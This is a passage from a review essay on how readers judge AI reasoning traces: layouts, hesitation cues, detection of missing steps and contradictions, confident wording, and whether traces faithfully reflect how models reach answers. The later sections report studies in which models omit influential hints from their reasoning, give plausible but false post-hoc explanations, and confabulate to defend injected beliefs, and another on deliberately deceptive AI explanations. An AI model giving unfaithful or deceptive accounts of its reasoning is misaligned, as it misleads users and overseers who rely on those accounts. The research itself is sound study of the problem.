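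The preference for plans is also slight, since the plan layout beat plain steps by only two votes. Participants' other answers suggest why some liked structure. Fifteen said the plan best showed how the steps related to each other, while 6 chose plain steps. Sixteen said the plan made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while 15 chose subproblems and only 4 chose plain steps. But 21 chose plain steps as the clearest account of how the model solved the problem, compared with 11 for the plan. Participants also rated plain steps the easiest to understand, at 4.12 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the plan and 3.28 for subproblems.

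To find an error, the reader has to follow the calculation itself, comparing each line with the one before it. A plan gives an overview that may feel like help with checking, but the reader then also has to match each line to an earlier description, and an error may seem to belong in either place. Headings don't necessarily show which steps matter. Participants agreed little about which step was most important in any layout, and slightly less with the plan than with plain steps.

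This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The layouts also differed in length, wording and detail. Only the subproblem and template layouts had errors planted in the factual questions, so the mix of errors was not the same across layouts. The errors planted in the plan layout may also have been unusually confusing. Of the 12 participants who located one, none correctly identified its type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

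The traces were also short, averaging fewer than four steps, so a plan had little to organise. Readers of a trace several thousand words long might need headings to find anything in it. Interactive layouts that let readers open or hide parts of a trace might provide an overview without the repetition.

### Whether visible hesitation helps

When a model writes "wait, that's wrong", readers might notice a weak point in its reasoning. They might also doubt a sound answer, or trust the model more because it seems careful. Readers' comments support more than one of these possibilities.

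In the user study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays reasoning traces visually, some participants felt more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitation. Most others reported feeling more confident, and one explained that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". The questions were too easy to show whether the doubt was useful, since participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw trace, and 16 and 17 with the two visual layouts.

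*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to isolating hesitation. In its experiment, 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle game in which a "helper" gives instructions and a "worker" places pieces. The worker's message was generic, described the move in more detail, or expressed doubt. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the worker's move was to be correct and how confident the worker seemed.

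| | Generic | Described | Hedged | Self-hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived correctness | 77.6 | 67.3 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| Apparent confidence | 85.5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Rating for correct moves minus rating for wrong ones | −0.1 | 16.8 | 27.7 | 8.8 |

People rated correct and wrong moves almost the same when the messages were generic, but rated correct moves nearly 28 points higher when the messages were hedged. That gap was about as large as in another group that could see the board (26.6 points). Detail accounts for some of this, since the described messages produced a gap of almost 17 points without making the worker seem less confident.

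The self-hedged messages, an exploratory condition, made the worker seem just as unsure but produced a much smaller gap. So expressing doubt is not enough to help people judge an answer. It probably helps most when it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. The messages were short and about a single move, so the results may not apply to a long trace that changes direction several times.

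In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected its own misinformation than when an expert or a webpage corrected it. They described the self-correction as a sign that the chatbot was honest, could find and fix errors, and was continuing to learn.

Everyone in the experiment saw the chatbot make an error, and only the source of the correction differed, so the result doesn't show that a trace with a visible mistake earns more trust than one without. The chatbot also presented the misinformation to the user as fact, whereas a model that corrects itself within a trace does so before answering. Readers might see that as honest too, but they might also wonder what other mistakes the model missed.

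Readers who do take hesitation as a warning may be relying on a poor signal. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares how often sentences beginning with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" appear before and after the point at which a model has settled on its answer. In traces from Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B, "wait" and "but" were among the most common of these words both before and after that point, so a reader can't tell from "wait" whether the model is still reconsidering.

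Backtracking is easier for readers to use when it changes the result. If a model replaces 10:25 with 11:05 and explains that an hour has 60 minutes, readers can check that reason, whereas "Wait, let me double-check" gives them nothing to check. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of backtracking, so it is unknown whether readers distinguish between them.

### An experiment that holds length fixed

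Few studies vary indirectness while holding length fixed, and none of the experiments on traces or layouts described here does so. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how to change one feature of an explanation at a time. The researchers varied how certain the reasoning sounded by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely", and checked that the swaps did not change its length. They assigned the tone at random, regardless of whether the reasoning contained an error.

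A similar experiment on indirectness would need four versions of each solution. Here is the meeting problem again, with 12 words in each short version and 24 in each long one:

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Short | An hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and 25 more minutes makes 11:05. | It ends at 10:25. No, an hour has 60 minutes, so 11:05. |
| Long | The meeting lasts 85 minutes, which is an hour and 25 minutes. An hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and 25 more minutes makes 11:05. | Adding 85 to 940 gives 1025, or 10:25. No, an hour has 60 minutes. 10:40 is an hour later, and 25 more makes 11:05. |

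Comparing the columns shows the effect of indirectness, and comparing the rows shows the effect of length. The direct and indirect versions can't match perfectly, because the direct version has extra detail where the indirect one has a false start. Including both short and long versions shows how much the extra detail matters by itself.

Each participant would see each problem only once, and the researchers would rotate the versions so that every problem appeared in all four. Half of the final answers would be wrong. Participants would accept or reject each answer, say how confident they were, and complete a question that tests whether they followed the reasoning. The researchers would record reading time. They could place hesitation at the faulty step in some wrong solutions and at a sound step in others to test whether it works as a warning. Separate versions for repetition and abandoned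 attempts would show whether readers react to them differently.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most so far. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, it would need roughly 350 judgments of each version. If each person judged eight problems, two in each version, that would take about 180 participants, and somewhat more because one person's judgments tend to be similar. For most layouts, Lim and colleagues had about 25 judgments of traces with errors and 25 of correct ones.

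## Which flaws in reasoning readers notice

Displayed reasoning can help readers catch a wrong answer only if they notice the flaws in the reasoning. Some flaws are much easier to notice than others, and the kind readers miss most often may also be the most common.

### Three kinds of flaw

Suppose someone asks whether Ana can catch a ferry that sails at 6:00. Check-in closes 15 minutes before that. Ana leaves home at 5:10 and has a 30-minute drive. She can catch it, and every explanation below reaches that answer (the wording is invented):

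| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Sound | Ana arrives at 5:40. Check-in closes at 5:45, so she can board. |
| Missing step | Ana arrives at 5:40. The ferry sails at 6:00, so she can board. |
| Contradiction | Ana arrives at 5:40. Check-in closes at 5:45, before she gets there, so she can board. |
| Invented fact | Ana arrives at 5:40. She has already checked in online, so she can board. |

An omission is a missing step that the conclusion depends on. Here the conclusion is still correct. But if the drive took 40 minutes, the same reasoning would wrongly conclude that Ana could board after arriving at 5:50, when check-in had already closed. A contradiction is a set of statements that can't all be true. An invented fact, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a detail with no basis in the question.

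Readers can find a contradiction by reading the explanation alone, but they have to compare the explanation with the question to catch an invented fact. To catch a missing step, they have to know what should be there, because nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

### How often readers reported each flaw

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues tested all three flaws on 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, followed by its verdict. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning. The researchers either left it unchanged or altered it by removing an important sentence, reversing the meaning of one, or adding a detail that was not in the picture or the description.

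Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

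Some people reported an error when nobody had planted one. If 15.5% would have reported one whatever they read, then only about 28% of the others noticed the missing step, compared with 63% for the contradiction and 60% for the invented fact.

The low figure for missing steps may understate how well readers notice gaps. The researchers acknowledge that people may have found some of the missing steps too obvious to need stating. The wording of the question could also have mattered, because someone who noticed a gap might not call it a factual or logical error. On the other hand, most people who use a chatbot aren't asked whether its reasoning contains an error, so they may miss more than the study's participants did.

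Models also have trouble detecting missing steps. Park and colleagues asked six models the same question, and the models caught 30% to 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. When the researchers gave a model judge definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79% of missing steps, up from 31%, with no more false alarms. Definitions might also help people, but the researchers did not test this.

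### Missing steps in real model output

The researchers also had the six models explain their own judgments of 200 scenarios, and used GPT-5.2 to label the flaws in those explanations. The models included GPT-5.2 itself, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Missing steps were the most common flaw for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%.

These figures are probably shares of the flaws, although the paper describes them as shares of all the explanations. In a follow-up test with three different prompts, only 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's explanations had a flaw of any kind, so more than half of them could not have been missing steps.

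Even the lower rate may be too high. With the same instructions, the judge flagged 20% of the explanations that human reviewers had confirmed had no flaws.

The number of missing steps a judge finds also depends on its instructions. When the researchers told the judge to look specifically for missing premises, it found 90% of the planted ones but also reported flaws in half of the clean explanations. Any concise explanation leaves something out, so the count depends on which omissions the judge treats as flaws. Missing steps may well be the most common flaw, as the researchers conclude, but these results don't establish how common they are.

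### Whether readers trust flawed reasoning when they like the verdict

Park and colleagues argue that users often overlook flaws in the reasoning when they agree with the verdict. Part of their evidence is that agreement correlated strongly with trust (0.82), while reporting an error correlated negatively with both agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45).

The high correlation between agreement and trust is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers took scenarios from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable, and made half of the verdicts contradict the label. People mostly disagreed with those verdicts, which would have lowered agreement and trust together and produced a strong correlation even among people who read the reasoning carefully. Readers also did not ignore flaws, since trust fell from 3.23 to 2.33 when the reasoning contained a contradiction and to 2.22 when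 it contained an invented fact.

The paper's appendix separates the two kinds of verdict, which makes for a better test:

| | Verdict matches label: reported an error | Trust | Verdict contradicts label: reported an error | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented fact | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

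When the reasoning had no planted flaw, average agreement was 5.86 if the verdict matched the label and 2.54 if it didn't, so the label is a reasonable guide to which verdicts people liked.

The verdict affected trust more than the reasoning did. People trusted the system more when it gave contradictory reasoning for a verdict they tended to like (3.10) than when it gave clean reasoning for one they tended to dislike (1.97). But a contradiction still lowered trust by 1.35 points for verdicts people tended to like. It lowered trust by only 0.42 points for verdicts they tended to dislike, probably because trust was already near the bottom of the scale.

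Liking the verdict also didn't clearly make people worse at noticing flaws. A contradiction raised the share who reported an error by 51 percentage points with the more popular verdicts and 55 with the less popular ones. For missing steps, the increases were 27 and 21 points. The verdict's popularity made a larger difference to how many people reported an error when the reasoning had no planted flaw. People who disliked a verdict seem to have been more willing to say the reasoning was wrong, which is not unreasonable, since they may have thought sound reasoning would not lead to that verdict.

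Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error trusted the system less (1.99 on average) than those who didn't (3.12), whose trust was close to that of people who read clean reasoning (3.23). The verdict accounts for some of this gap, because people who disliked it were more likely to report errors and less likely to trust the system.

The researchers also counted how often people missed a flaw and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. For missing steps, one table gives 27.5% and another gives 35% to 42%. It is unclear which is correct, but both are well above the 9% to 14.5% for contradictions and invented facts.

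The evidence supports the claim that people trust flawed reasoning about as much as sound reasoning when they don't notice the flaw, and that liking the verdict raises their trust in both. This is narrower than the claim the researchers make.

### Rejecting a right answer because of bad reasoning

Noticing a flaw doesn't always lead to a better decision. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed each of 68 people six answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Three answers had correct reasoning and three had flawed reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither.

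| | Correct reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Certain | No cue | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 94% | 86% | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Trust in the information (1 to 5) | 4.09 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.77 | 5.47 | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

People accepted fewer answers when the reasoning was flawed, even though the answers were probably always right. In the published example, the answer is that Miami is not on the West Coast, whichever reasoning the participant sees. The flawed version places Miami in California, then notes that it is on the Atlantic and still reaches the right conclusion. The researchers describe inserting flaws into the reasoning and never mention changing an answer, but they don't say outright that every answer was correct.

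If every answer was right, every rejection was a mistake, and flawed reasoning raised the rate of mistakes from 6% to 14%, or about 16 more in 204 decisions. One participant described the conflict: "the final answer seemed more right, while reasoning said something else". People who can't check an answer have reason to doubt it when the reasoning doesn't match, but many participants probably knew where Miami is. Without any wrong answers, the study can't show whether noticing flaws also helps people reject answers that are wrong.

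Sun and colleagues also varied how the reasoning appeared. People accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared with the answer, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 68 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment can't support the researchers' claim that incorrect reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did, because it had no group without reasoning.

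### When a contradiction gives away a wrong answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta was right half the time. Some of its responses included an explanation written by GPT-4o, clickable sources, or both.

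| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Overall accuracy (calculated) | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more likely.

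Explanations increased agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose slightly. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of that reduction.

People opened a source in only 26% of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who open sources may already be more careful, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference.

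Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one case, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't (*p* = 0.002).

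Contradictions therefore seem to have helped people reject wrong answers. However, the researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, and they occurred in only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. Even when shown a contradiction, people accepted the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

That is hard to reconcile with the moral verdicts, where 69% of people reported a contradiction. One difference is that Park and colleagues asked directly about errors, whereas Kim and colleagues recorded only whether people gave a different answer. Someone can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which to believe. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to defer to the conclusion when it contradicted the analysis before it.

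Readers also notice some gaps in logic. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, before and after feedback from an AI. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong, and half the groups saw explanations from GPT-3, a model now several generations old. Wrong feedback was more persuasive with an explanation, but less so when the explanation didn't logically support it, at least for false headlines.

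One of the explanations gives two reasons for accepting a headline about expansion plans at Newsmax, an American news channel: the channel supported Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Neither fact shows that Newsmax planned to expand. Readers can notice this gap just by asking whether the reasons support the conclusion. To notice the flaw in the ferry example, they would also have to remember the check-in rule.

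### Confident and hesitant wording

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a single sentence expressing certainty or uncertainty affected whether people accepted an answer at least as much as the quality of the reasoning did. People accepted 96% of answers with a sentence expressing certainty and 84% of those with one expressing uncertainty. This gap of 12 points compares with 8 points between answers with correct and flawed reasoning. Both kinds of sentence appeared equally often with correct and flawed reasoning, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

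Park and colleagues changed the tone more subtly, by swapping a few words within the reasoning:

| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 50.4% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Agreement (1 to 7) | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 2.56 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

The paper concludes that confident wording makes readers scrutinize explanations less, but its figures seem to include explanations with no planted flaw. The average for the three kinds of flaw alone would be about 58%, well above any figure in the table. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as real detections. However, the paper reports that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that at least some of it came from readers overlooking real flaws.

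Tone changed trust in Sun and colleagues' experiment but not in the one on moral verdicts, possibly because participants in the first saw both certain and uncertain sentences and could compare them. Participants who judged the moral verdicts saw only one explanation. A sentence about the model's own certainty is also easier to notice than a few changed words.

How a model expresses doubt also matters. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most with help from the July 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase expressing doubt.

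| | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's not clear, but…" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

(The people without AI never saw its answers, so their agreement shows how often they reached the same answer independently.)

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant. But the AI was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less would have helped. With a more accurate AI, the same caution could lead to more wrong answers.

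The researchers also chose at random which answers would express doubt, so people could not use the phrases to tell which answers to check. In the first-person group, accuracy was about the same on answers with the phrase (75.7%) and without it (73.6%). The phrase may have made people more careful in general. They reported searching the internet more often when they saw it (34.1% of the time, up from 23.0%).

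Other phrases can produce much larger differences. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", although the two phrases mean much the same.

An interface could also show the uncertainty of each reasoning step, which might direct readers to a flaw. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who answered medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Some saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, some saw a score for each step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted.

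Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers but less likely to check them with a search or the links provided. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. No version reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were hard. The scores may also not have matched the real errors, because models are often overconfident when wrong and Villavicencio and colleagues did not select responses based on how good the responses' uncertainty scores were.

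### Whether length hides flaws or exposes them

A missing step could be harder to notice in a long explanation, because readers have more steps to keep track of and the detail may make the reasoning look complete. The gap in the ferry example is fairly easy to see in two sentences, but it would be less obvious after a paragraph on the route, the traffic and the parking.

A longer explanation could make contradictions either easier or harder for readers to notice. It contains more pairs of statements that might conflict, since 4 statements make 6 pairs and 20 make 190. A model that has made an error may therefore be more likely to contradict itself if it writes more, which gives readers more chances to notice the error. But they have to remember the first statement when they reach the second, and the two may be far apart in a long text.

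Kim and colleagues found the contradictions in their materials by checking every pair of statements, which was practical because the responses were under 180 words. They caution that contradictions may have little or no effect in long, complex responses where readers need specialised knowledge to recognise them.

Users' comments give some support to the idea that length hides flaws. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing problems in reasoning traces often found the traces too long, repetitive and badly organised to follow. They also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a trace contained self-corrections or branches. But one participant looked for errors in the repetitive parts, so repetition may sometimes show readers where a model had difficulty.

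None of these studies directly tests whether length hides missing steps or exposes contradictions. Friedman and colleagues come closest, since their participants caught a contradictory conclusion most often in medium-length text. But they did not test missing steps, and each question appeared at only one length. Lim and colleagues planted errors in layouts that differed in more than length. Park and colleagues compared kinds of flaws but not texts of different lengths.

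A direct test would use a short and a long version of each explanation, with the same missing step in one pair and the same contradiction in another. It would also need error-free versions at both lengths, because people may report more errors in a long text even when it has none.

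## Whether reasoning that looks right reflects how the model reached its answer

A reader can check every step of a model's reasoning, find no flaw, and still not know how the model reached its answer. The reasoning could leave out whatever decided the answer, or describe a method the model never used.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, draw nearly the same distinction, but call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding.

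An explanation can have either property without the other. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. It cites medical measurements that a doctor would expect, but it actually relies on something irrelevant, such as the weekday of the appointment. The table extends their example to all four combinations (the wording is invented):

| What the model relies on | Its explanation | Plausible | Faithful |
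|---|---|---|---|
| Past seizures | High risk, because the patient has had two seizures. | Yes | Yes |
| Weekday of the appointment | High risk, because of the white blood cell count. | Yes | No |
| Weekday of the appointment | High risk, because the appointment is on a Tuesday. | No | Yes |
| Weekday of the appointment | High risk, because the patient has a long surname. | No | No |

The second explanation is the most dangerous because it gives the doctor no reason to look further. The third sounds absurd, but it would show the doctor that the model is useless.

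Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can get an answer wrong and still faithfully explain the reasoning behind it.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method of explanation to fail on some inputs. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

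### Why human ratings measure only plausibility

Researchers measure plausibility by having people rate a model's reasoning, as Bhambri and colleagues did with DeepSeek R1's traces. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings can't show whether the reasoning is faithful, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its answer.

The instructions for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) ask annotators to judge whether a trace reflects the model's internal reasoning, and list gaps, contradictions and missing steps as signs that it doesn't. But these flaws in the text don't establish whether the trace is faithful. A model that skipped a step could write a faithful trace with a gap in it, and a model could also invent a smooth trace after reaching its answer.

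Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany right answers, but the highlights would never show what the model used to reach its answer. Similarly, the students in Cohen and colleagues' study may have scored higher with GPT-5's explanations whether or not those explanations were faithful.

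Researchers have no record of a model's true reasoning to compare its explanation with, so they test faithfulness by changing something and observing what the model does. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) acknowledges that every such test is a proxy.

### Cutting or altering the trace

Agarwal and colleagues describe two tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023. In "early answering", researchers cut the trace off partway and have the model answer from what is left. In "adding mistakes", they insert an error into the trace and check whether the answer changes. If a model still answers $408 for the 17 tickets when its trace stops after the first sentence, or when the trace gives 17 × 20 as 350, the missing or altered steps probably didn't produce the answer. The more often answers stay the same after such changes, the less faithful the traces appear.

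Deleting a single step from the middle of the reasoning is a stricter test than cutting off the end. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* explains that deleting a step tests whether that step is necessary, rather than whether some opening portion is enough.

If planting an error in the reasoning trace changes the model's answer, the answer's text depended on the trace, though the trace may still omit other things that mattered. If the answer stays the same, the trace is weak evidence about the underlying computation, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026). But a capable model might notice the error and work around it, in which case the reasoning it writes afterwards could still be essential to the answer.

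### Hints in the question

In another test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the expert in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

Checking whether a model mentions the hint is a fairly narrow test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned hints more often than earlier models did, but it cautions that many factors besides the inserted hint could affect an answer.

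The result also depends on what counts as mentioning the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, all from cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The measured rates of faithfulness differed by up to 12.9 percentage points overall and by up to 43.4 points for a single type of hint. The ranking of the models also changed. One classifier only searched for words that referred to the hint, so it would count a trace as faithful even if the trace mentioned the hint in passing and then gave a different reason for the answer.

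A model's reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer even when the prompt contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared models' answers to opposite questions, such as whether one place is north of another and whether it is south of it. Some answers contradicted each other. The order of the places seemed to influence the answers, but the models' output never mentioned this.

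### Reasoning inserted into the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the extra text into the trace itself, where the model treats it as its own. They used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

The researchers inserted a decision to leave that item out, with either an extreme reason, that the model hates humans, or a more plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups have co-opted Einstein's name. After the model continued the trace and wrote its list, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and a model judge checked whether the reply disclosed the inserted reason.

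| | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appeared, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item appeared, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item appeared, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The trace can affect the answer. But the inserted text was an explicit decision ("NO Einstein"), so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary sentences in a trace have a similar effect.

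The replies show that a post-hoc explanation can sound reasonable yet omit the real cause. They often gave diversity of fields as the reason for the answer. Researchers rarely know why a model gave an answer, but in this case they did because they had supplied the cause themselves.

The disclosure rates for plausible reasons may be too low, because the researchers appear to have asked the question after every response, including those in which the item did appear. With the plausible reason, DeepSeek R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists, so it could have disclosed the reason for as many as 63% of those omissions (35.3 ÷ 56.4). For extreme reasons, the same calculation raises R1's rate only from 5.1% to 6.9%, so the finding that models rarely disclose those still holds. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

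*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the internal states of six reasoning models to change which topic each believed the user had requested for a haiku. They report that models made up explanations to defend the false belief.

### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation reflects how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, if a model predicts heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer would expect age to affect its prediction for the next patient too.

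Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from data on health, business and ethics. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

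gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors (0.10 ÷ 0.30), so the gain is 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself.

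Much of the benefit of seeing a model's reasoning may not be specific to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict other models' answers to questions about a passage of text. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning made predictions of Llama 3's answers 24.0 percentage points more accurate. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Roughly three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the questions, which would help predict any model's answers. The test measures whether an explanation helps predict a model's answers, and an explanation can do that without describing how the model reached them.

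Explanations can also mislead. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer (7.7% for GPT-5.2). In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

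People seem to benefit less than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first after seeing its answer to a related question and again after also seeing its explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

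Participants did best when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Other explanations were convincing but irrelevant. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. In cases like this one, an explanation could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

In the same study, explanations raised model judges' accuracy by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, a model judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. The gains Mayne and colleagues report also come from model predictors, so they may overstate what a human reader would learn.

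### Asking people which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell how the parts of a trace depend on each other. They used 15 school mathematics problems and traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B. To find the real dependencies, they followed these steps:

1. Split the trace into sentences and choose a later one as the target.
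2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave the others in place.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again from that point.
4. Compare the new sentence with the original. If the meaning has changed, the deleted sentence influenced the target.

In symbols, sentence *s*ᵢ influences a later sentence *s*ₜ if and only if

M(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ M(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*ᵢ), where *i* < *t* − 1.

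Here *q* is the question, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "does not have the same meaning as". The condition on *i* excludes the sentence just before the target, because a model would write that sentence again.

The models always chose the most likely token, so random variation could not change the target. Another model rated how similar the two sentences were. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

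Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a problem and the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%).

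Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. A score below chance suggests that something drew people to the wrong sentences. The gap between the two models also shows how much the average depends on which traces are used. With only 50 questions, another set could easily have produced a somewhat higher or lower score.

### When filler is the influential sentence

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options were:

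| Option | Earlier sentence |
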